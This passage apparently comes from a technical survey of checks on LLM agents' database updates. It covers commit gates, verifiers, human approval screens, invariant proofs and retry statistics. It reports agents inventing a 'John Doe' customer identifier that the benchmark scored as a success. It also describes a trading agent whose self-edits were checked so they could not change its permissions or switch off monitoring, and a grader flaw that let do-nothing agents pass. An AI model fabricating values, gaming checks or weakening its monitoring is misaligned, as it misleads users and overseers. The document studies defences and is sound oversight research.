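The paper also tested a *portfolio* of checks. For each proposal, a controller chose among 37 small plans that combined model reviews, the separate copy, a condition the database checks, and referral to a person. It based the choice on facts available at the time, such as the age of the data.

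| Policy | Unsafe commits | Goal met safely without a person | Referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit everything | 44.2% | 55.7% | 0% |
| Two models, shared source | 27.8% | 40.6% | 0% |
| Qwen, separate copy | 16.5% | 45.6% | 0% |
| Database condition, then Qwen on the separate copy | 0.8% | 31.4% | 56.2% |
| Portfolio | 1.9% | 38.2% | 31.4% |

The two safest policies look better than they would in practice, because the simulation assumes that a person always decides safely. The portfolio also performed badly on some unfamiliar faults. Unsafe commits reached 16% for one type of fault and 26% for another when that type was left out of the data used to build the portfolio.

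A judge adds little if a developer can write the whole safety rule as a condition. In a live test on a real database, a condition that covered the whole rule and ran as part of the write allowed no unsafe commits in 216 episodes, and 81.0% of tasks ended safely. Two models with a separate source had an unsafe commit rate of 5.6% and completed 40.7% of tasks.

### What checking does to a longer task

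A single order is a short task, but an agent handling a customer's complaint may take dozens of steps, and a rejection at one step affects the later ones. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Verifier Tax* using τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark used to test NOMOS. They ran 2,970 episodes with two open models, comparing a plain agent with agents that also had a planner and a verifier. Each setup used the same model for every role.

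A *safe success* reaches the right final state without breaking the company's procedures, and an *unsafe success* reaches it by breaking them. The table compares the plain agent with the version whose verifier had the policy rules in its prompt.

| Model and domain | Success, plain | Success, verified | Safe success, plain | Safe success, verified | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
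| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

The verified version used at least twice as many tokens, and its overall success rate stayed within 3.4 percentage points of the plain agent's. Safety improved most clearly for GLM on airline tasks, where safe successes rose from 0.7% to 4.7% and unsafe ones fell from 28.0% to 20.7%. In the other three comparisons, safe success rose by less than one point. Verification also slowed GPT-OSS at first. By the fifth turn, the plain agent had completed 16.0% of airline tasks and the verified one 9.3%, but by the fifteenth they were almost level. In a separate test on retail tasks, success stopped rising at 30 turns even when the limit was 80, so a shortage of turns wasn't the main problem.

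Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions and conclude that agents can't recover from a rejection. In 28 episodes, the verifier rejected three attempts in a row for the same reason, and the system then let the last one through. Only one of these episodes succeeded, which gives the conclusion some support. But the 94% is hard to reconcile with the table, because if the verifier had stopped nearly every violation, most of the remaining successes should have been safe. The verifier and the final audit probably used different definitions of a violation.

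Most of GPT-OSS's retail violations involved invented identifiers. In one case, a customer declined to give identifying details, and the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postal code 12345. The lookup worked, and the benchmark scored the task as a success. A coded gate suits this problem better than a model judge, because a program can check whether an identifier appeared earlier in the session. But a model judge isn't always so ineffective, and in NOMOS's comparison, a model verifier did about as well as the coded gate.

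### What a person needs to see

People can use knowledge that isn't in the system, but only if the approval screen shows them what they are approving. For order C, a manager would need something like this:

| On the screen | For order C |
|---|---|
| Changed fields | status of order C, from "draft" to "approved" |
| Affected records | commitments rise from 8,500 to 9,900, out of 10,000 |
| Failed or unknown checks | none failed; unknown whether the printer takes A3 |
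| Sources | price from quote Q3; "must take A3" from the request, with links to both |

The manager sees the unknown result and can open the quote to look for the paper size. If the screen showed only the patch, she would probably approve it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` allows whatever the script contains.

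*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that links earlier actions to their combined consequence. For example, if orders over 2,000 need a director's approval, a manager should be able to see that order C is the second half of a split purchase.

A clearer display doesn't always make human reviewers more accurate. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in records of an agent's work. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

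More requests make this problem worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so each request for approval makes a careless "yes" to the next one more likely. Its results come from a model of reviewers, not from tests on people, but an example shows why the effect matters. Suppose five of a day's 200 orders are bad. If the verifier sends the manager the ten most doubtful orders, including four of the bad ones, and she catches 90% of those four, she stops 3.6 bad orders on average. If it sends her all 200 and her catch rate drops to 50%, she stops only 2.5.

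Asking a person only once, at the end of a long task, isn't a good way to save attention either, because a later check leaves more work to redo. In a study with eight participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that people dealt with an agent's mistakes by going through its history from the beginning, correcting the error, and redoing the work that followed.

### A trading agent with and without approval

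*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a trading agent that ran for seven and a half weeks at live market prices without real money. Each night the agent reviewed its day and proposed changes to its own trading rules. A program checked that the strategy file hadn't changed since the agent read it, that the version number went up, and that the proposal didn't change the agent's permissions or switch off monitoring.

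For the first two and a half weeks, the operator also had to approve each change. The agent made six proposals, and the operator approved four and rejected two. Both rejected proposals had passed every coded check. They would have bought chip stocks after a rise in price, and the operator believed that prices in that industry move in cycles and would come back down. One approved proposal fixed a bug that kept a limit from ever applying, because the limit was written as a percentage but compared with a decimal.

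For the next five weeks, the nightly changes took effect automatically once they passed the coded checks, which rejected none of the 56. Changes proposed through the operator's chat still needed approval, and he used that channel to remove 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added on its own. The median delay was eight days.

Zhang and Li interpret this as review happening later instead of disappearing. Later review works for a trading rule, which the operator can delete, but not for trades the rule has already made. The evidence is also thin, because the one operator is the paper's first author, the market changed between the two periods, and removing a rule doesn't prove it was wrong.

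Approval took a median of 8.8 hours and once took more than three days. The data has far more time to change during approval than during the half minute a model takes to write a patch. AllPath therefore compares each proposed change with the current file when the operator opens it, and repeats the coded checks when it applies the change.

The screens could also mislead the operator. For several days, all four live strategies had the status "draft", so nothing was monitoring them and their automatic sell rules were off. Every page still displayed them as normal. The program now puts a permanent "not monitored" label on such strategies.

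### Deciding which proposals need a judge

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that first refuses any action a rule forbids, then allows any that is low-risk, and sends only the rest to a person. The system sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Uncertainty also matters, because a cheap order that nobody can interpret may need more attention than an expensive one that matches its request exactly.

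| Proposal | Can it be undone? | Stakes | What is uncertain | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order from suspended vendor V9 | not relevant | not relevant | nothing; it breaks a rule | refuse, without asking anyone |
| Correct a spelling mistake in order C | yes | low | nothing | commit after the coded checks |
| Save order C as a draft | yes | low | whether the printer takes A3 | ask a model judge, and attach its answer to the draft |
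| Send order C to the vendor | with difficulty | 1,400 | the judge's answer may be wrong | ask the manager |
| New order while order B's amount is unreadable | not yet relevant | unknown | a missing fact | retrieve the amount, then check again |

The last row saves the manager from guessing at something the system could look up. When judges disagree or can't tell, the proposal should go to a person. When they agree, the system should count judges that used the same data as one. It also shouldn't rely on a model's stated confidence. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, a gate based on confidence let through 44.2% unsafe commits, the same as with no gate.

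The threshold for requiring approval can be too low or too high. A manager who must approve every order over 50 will soon approve them without looking. If the department lets orders under 500 through automatically, an agent can split a 1,400 purchase into three orders that each avoid review, so the verifier should calculate the stakes from all related orders together.

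## What an accepted update has been shown to satisfy

Suppose the verifier commits order C with vendor V7, status "draft" and a price of 1,400 copied from quote Q3. The department's commitments now total 9,900. The commit supports a precise claim about the purchasing record, but it's easy to infer more than that.

Let $\text{Inv}(S)$ mean that state $S$ satisfies every declared state invariant, and let $S_0$ be the state when the verifier started work. The claim rests on three assumptions:

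- The first state satisfies the invariants.
- Every write passes through the verifier.
- The verifier evaluates the invariants correctly on the trial state and commits exactly that state, with no other write in between.

If all three hold, every committed state satisfies the invariants. The proof is by induction and has two parts:

$$\text{Inv}(S_0), \qquad \text{Inv}(S_n) \Rightarrow \text{Inv}(S_{n+1}) \ \text{ for every } n.$$

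We assume the first part. For the second, suppose $S_n$ is valid and a proposal arrives. If the verifier rejects it, the state stays the same and is still valid. If the verifier accepts it, the new state is the trial state, which the verifier has just found valid. Nothing else can change the state, so every later state is valid too.

Like Chang and Geng's proof for Mnemosyne, this argument makes no assumption about the model. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* proves a similar theorem that holds even if an attacker writes the proposals. That theorem covers only safety, meaning that bad things don't happen, so a verifier that refused every order would also satisfy it.

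If the verifier relies on a stored total $T$, the budget rule alone isn't enough for the induction. When $T$ is too low, the verifier can accept a write that takes the real total over the budget. The proof has to use a stronger condition, that the real total is within the budget and that $T$ equals the real total, and every accepted write has to preserve both parts. *täkōFormal* (2026), which applies this method to computer memory hardware, calls such a condition an *inductive invariant*.

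The verifier checks authorization, sources and freshness for a single write, so it establishes them only for the moment of the commit. If the vendor withdraws quote Q3 next week, order C will no longer have a valid source, even though it had one when the verifier committed it.

### When an assumption fails

**A write bypasses the verifier.** Someone imports an old spreadsheet straight into the database, adding an order for 500 and raising commitments to 10,400. The verifier's log still contains only valid entries, so an auditor who read only the log would find nothing wrong. The department can prevent most of this by letting only the verifier's account write to the database, but administrators usually keep their own access. People in charge may also override the rules. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* allows them to commit changes that violate invariants.

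**The verifier has a bug.** Suppose a programmer passes the old state to the budget check instead of the trial state. The old total of 8,500 is within the budget, so the verifier accepts the original order C for 1,800, which takes the total to 10,300. It then rejects the next order, however small, because the total was already over budget before that order was proposed.

The state may already be invalid, for example because somebody deleted a vendor that an old order still refers to. An inconsistency-tolerant method still lets the verifier commit order C, but it guarantees only that no accepted write broke a case of a rule that held before the write. A developer can find such problems by checking every invariant against the existing data before turning the verifier on.

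### A state check that passed an agent that had written nothing

A check can return the right answer and still cause errors by leaving the state changed. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found an example in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The benchmark's grading function compares the agent's final database with the one a reference solution would produce. To produce the reference version, the function resets the database and runs the reference solution on it, but it never restores the agent's version.

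The function's answer is correct because the function records a fingerprint of the agent's result before the reset. The benchmark's own program uses that answer, so it isn't affected. But Chen's evaluation program graded each episode separately after the session ended, when the database already contained the reference solution, so an agent that wrote nothing to the database and said goodbye passed the database check.

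| | Original grading | Corrected grading |
|---|---|---|
| Database passes, out of 4,320 episodes | 4,194 | 2,883 |
| Overall success | 94.3% | 65.5% |

Chen obtained the corrected figures by replaying the recorded tool calls on a clean database. All 33,402 tool responses matched the originals exactly, which is good evidence that the replay was faithful. The correction lowered the four models' scores by different amounts, between 24 and 34 points, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first to third.

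A verifier for updates could fail in a similar way. If its trial copy shares data with the full state, a rejected order might remain in the data that the next check reads. Chen's tests for graders can be adapted to look for this:

- Checking a proposal leaves the full state unchanged, even if the check crashes.
- Checking the same proposal twice on the same state gives the same answer.
- The answer doesn't depend on which other proposals the verifier checked earlier.
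- The verifier refuses a known bad order and accepts a known good one.

To measure how well the original tests worked, Chen planted seven kinds of defect in the graders for three sets of tasks. The tests caught 54 of the 57 defective graders that behaved measurably differently from a correct one. The three they missed, one in each set of tasks, all had the same defect. The grader suppressed its internal errors, so the test for error handling recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure. A developer who counts "not applicable" as a pass would overlook this defect.

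### What a formal proof of the verifier would add

The bounded search for *MemTX* covers more than tests, which check only the cases someone runs, but less than a formal proof, which can cover every possible input.

A proof about a mathematical description of the verifier does not show that the program matches the description. *Keel* (2026) supplies this missing proof for a program that checks proofs inside an operating system's kernel, its privileged core. The proof shows that the running code never gets stuck, handles memory safely, and accepts only what the checker's formal definition accepts. A comparable proof for the purchasing verifier would rule out the bug in which it checked the old state, as long as the formal definition required checking the trial state.

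Such proofs can be very long. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) used AI agents to verify the small operating system xv6, and the part of the proof covering the kernel's abstractions and invariants has 145,938 lines. An agent later translated the whole proof into another proof language, Lean, which roughly halved its length. A purchasing verifier would be much smaller than an operating system, but it relies on a database, and its proof would have to cover the database's code or assume that the database works.

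What a proof guarantees also depends on the exact wording of its theorem. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check a guarantee about agents with long-term memory. Every value that reaches a sensitive tool must be one that the user typed or approved in exactly that form for that tool. The approval isn't tied to a task, a time or the other values in the call. If a manager approves the amount 1,400 for `create_order`, the agent may later use 1,400 with the same tool for a different order without asking again. The theorem would still hold, but a manager who heard only that the system had "machine-checked integrity" might expect the agent to ask again.

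Jiang and colleagues also state that "trusted" refers to a value's provenance and authorization, not to whether it is factually correct. Proving the verifier correct would not show that a value is factually correct either, because the verifier can use only the declared rules and the stored data.

### Valid and still wrong

If nobody notices that the request is for an A3 printer and quote Q3 is for an A4 one, order C for 1,400 passes every coded check, and the department buys the wrong printer.

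| Check | What it established for order C | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | the amount is a positive number | whether 1,400 is the right price |
| Invariants | commitments are at most 10,000, and the record lists V7 as active | conditions that nobody wrote down |
| Authorization | the step may create a draft order | whether the department should buy this printer |
| Source | the amount equals the one in quote Q3 | whether Q3 is for the right item |
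| Freshness | the stored quote hadn't changed at the commit | whether the vendor has changed its price without the record being updated |

A valid update can be wrong if the invariants leave out something important, here the paper size. In ShiftGuard's tests, the commit predicate never blocked any of the five dangers that no clause covered.

The stored state may also misdescribe the world. Suppose V7 went out of business last week and nobody updated the record. The check would still find V7 active, because it reads only the record. David Clark and David Wilson considered this problem in the 1980s, when they compared commercial and military computer security. *Commercial Security* explains that stock lists and ledgers describe physical things, so a company can count its actual stock and money and compare them with the data. A workshop report published by NIST has a chapter on the "correspondence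 of a system to reality". The purchasing department could compare its orders with what the vendors deliver and invoice, although this would usually reveal a mistake only after the purchase.

Finally, a permitted value can still be false. The schema accepts any text as the order's description, so the model could write "takes A3 paper" about the A4 printer. Bai and Cai say that PatchOptic doesn't cover some failures, including invented values that look permissible. In the benchmarks of structured output, models that almost always followed the schema still filled in many wrong values.

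### What PatchBoard prevented

PatchBoard's experiments measured how well the system completes tasks and which kinds of bad updates get past its checks. To measure task completion, Zhang and colleagues used ALFWorld, a simulation in which an agent carries out household tasks through text commands. Each system played 126 games five times, with at most 20 steps per game. An episode counted as solved only if the simulated household reached the target condition, so a valid record alone wasn't enough.

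| System | Episodes solved, out of 630 | Tokens per solved episode |
|---|---|---|
| PatchBoard | 533 (84.6%) | 45,500 |
| Flock | 388 (61.6%) | 64,200 |
| LangGraph | 194 (30.8%) | 368,300 |

All three systems used the same model, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking updates because the systems also divided the work differently. Flock, for example, had a planner and an executor but no worker that checked the proposed actions.

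Other tests come closer to isolating that effect. Workers that shared a memory without PatchBoard's validation solved fewer episodes, whether the memory was plain text or structured JSON. When Zhang and colleagues removed PatchBoard's components one at a time, success fell most after they removed the patch and schema interface or the restricted views. Some of the benefit therefore came from showing the model less, and the smallest view they tested, at 1,000 characters, worked best.

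PatchBoard and the two shared memories were also tested with 200 faults of each of three other types, in addition to the 200 unauthorized writes described earlier. The table shows how often each type of bad update was committed.

| Fault | Plain shared memory | Structured shared memory | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong path or type | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Unauthorized write | 68% | 52% | 0% |
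| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |

If the 200 faults of one type were a random sample of all such faults, finding none in the committed state would still be compatible with up to about 1.5% of such faults getting through. The zero counts are stronger evidence than this calculation implies, because the kernel checks every patch against explicit rules on syntax, types and paths.

No such rule checks whether a claim is true, and 86 of the 200 false claims (43%) entered the state, still fewer than entered the shared memories. The paper doesn't explain how PatchBoard stopped the others, though a model-driven worker that checks claims is a likely reason.

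A separate test used 240 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. PatchBoard, LangGraph and Flock had similar answer accuracy, but Flock, which lacks PatchBoard's patch validator, made the fewest claims without enough evidence. Zhang and colleagues present this as a limitation of their system and warn users not to treat a valid schema as a sign that the facts are correct. The result is also consistent with the fault test, because PatchBoard's validator checks a claim's form and who may write it, while the evidence for the claim depends on how well the workers search and judge.

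### What retrying does

A refused proposal usually leads to another attempt, which gives the model more chances to produce a wrong update that passes. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that on each attempt:

- 55% of proposals are right and the verifier accepts them;
- 5% are wrong and the verifier accepts them;
- the verifier rejects the remaining 40%.

If the model retries until the verifier accepts something, and every attempt has the same chances, the probability of committing a wrong update is

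$$0.05 + 0.40 \times 0.05 + 0.40^2 \times 0.05 + \dots = \frac{0.05}{1 - 0.40} = \frac{5}{60} \approx 8.3\%.$$

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove the general rule. If $a$ is the probability that an attempt is right and accepted, and $b$ the probability that it is wrong and accepted, then the share of wrong updates among those committed is $b/(a+b)$, and the average number of attempts is $1/(a+b)$. Here that is about 1.7 attempts. For 1,000 orders, the expected results are:

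| | One attempt each | Retry until accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right order committed | 550 | 917 |
| Wrong order committed | 50 | 83 |
| Nothing committed | 400 | 0 |

In both columns, 8.3% of the committed orders are wrong. Retrying adds many correct orders but also 33 wrong ones. Errors accumulate when each update builds on the previous one. If each update has the same 8.3% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of ten is wrong is $1 - (55/60)^{10}$, or about 58%.

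Real attempts don't all have the same chances, because some tasks are harder than others. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this with a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the department's orders are easy and half are hard:

| | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share after retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy orders | 80% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Hard orders | 30% | 8% | 21.1% |
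| Average | 55% | 5% | 11.7% |

The averages for a single attempt are the same as before, but retrying now leaves 11.7% of committed orders wrong instead of 8.3%. The hard orders get most of the retries, and they are also the most likely to end with a wrong proposal passing. Zhao and colleagues also found that error rates varied sharply between the steps of their test tasks, so a single average didn't describe the data.

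*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how far such an average can mislead. On a set of 128 mathematics problems, a small Llama model's attempts were correct 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts per problem would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

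Feedback also changes how likely an accepted update is to be correct. If the verifier rejects order C at 1,800 because it exceeds the budget, the model might look up the quote and correct the price. Or it might just lower the amount to 1,500, which satisfies the budget rule but has no better source than the 1,800 did.

Replacing the model with a stronger one doesn't necessarily make the verifier's acceptances more reliable. Iyengar compared 17 models on programming problems with a fixed set of tests. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o, which made fewer mistakes. A developer therefore has to measure the verifier's error rates again after changing the model.

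Repeating a coded check doesn't help, because it gives the same answer each time. Repeating a model's judgment may not help either. On one set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, because many wrong answers were accepted by most of the judges. Taking the majority did improve the results on a set of science questions.

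To lower the share of committed orders that are wrong, the department needs a check that catches errors the existing checks miss. In the first example, suppose comparing paper sizes and other specifications catches four out of five wrong orders that now pass, without rejecting any right ones. The chance that an attempt is wrong and accepted falls from 5% to 1%, and the share of committed orders that are wrong falls from 8.3% to about 1.8% (1 in 56).
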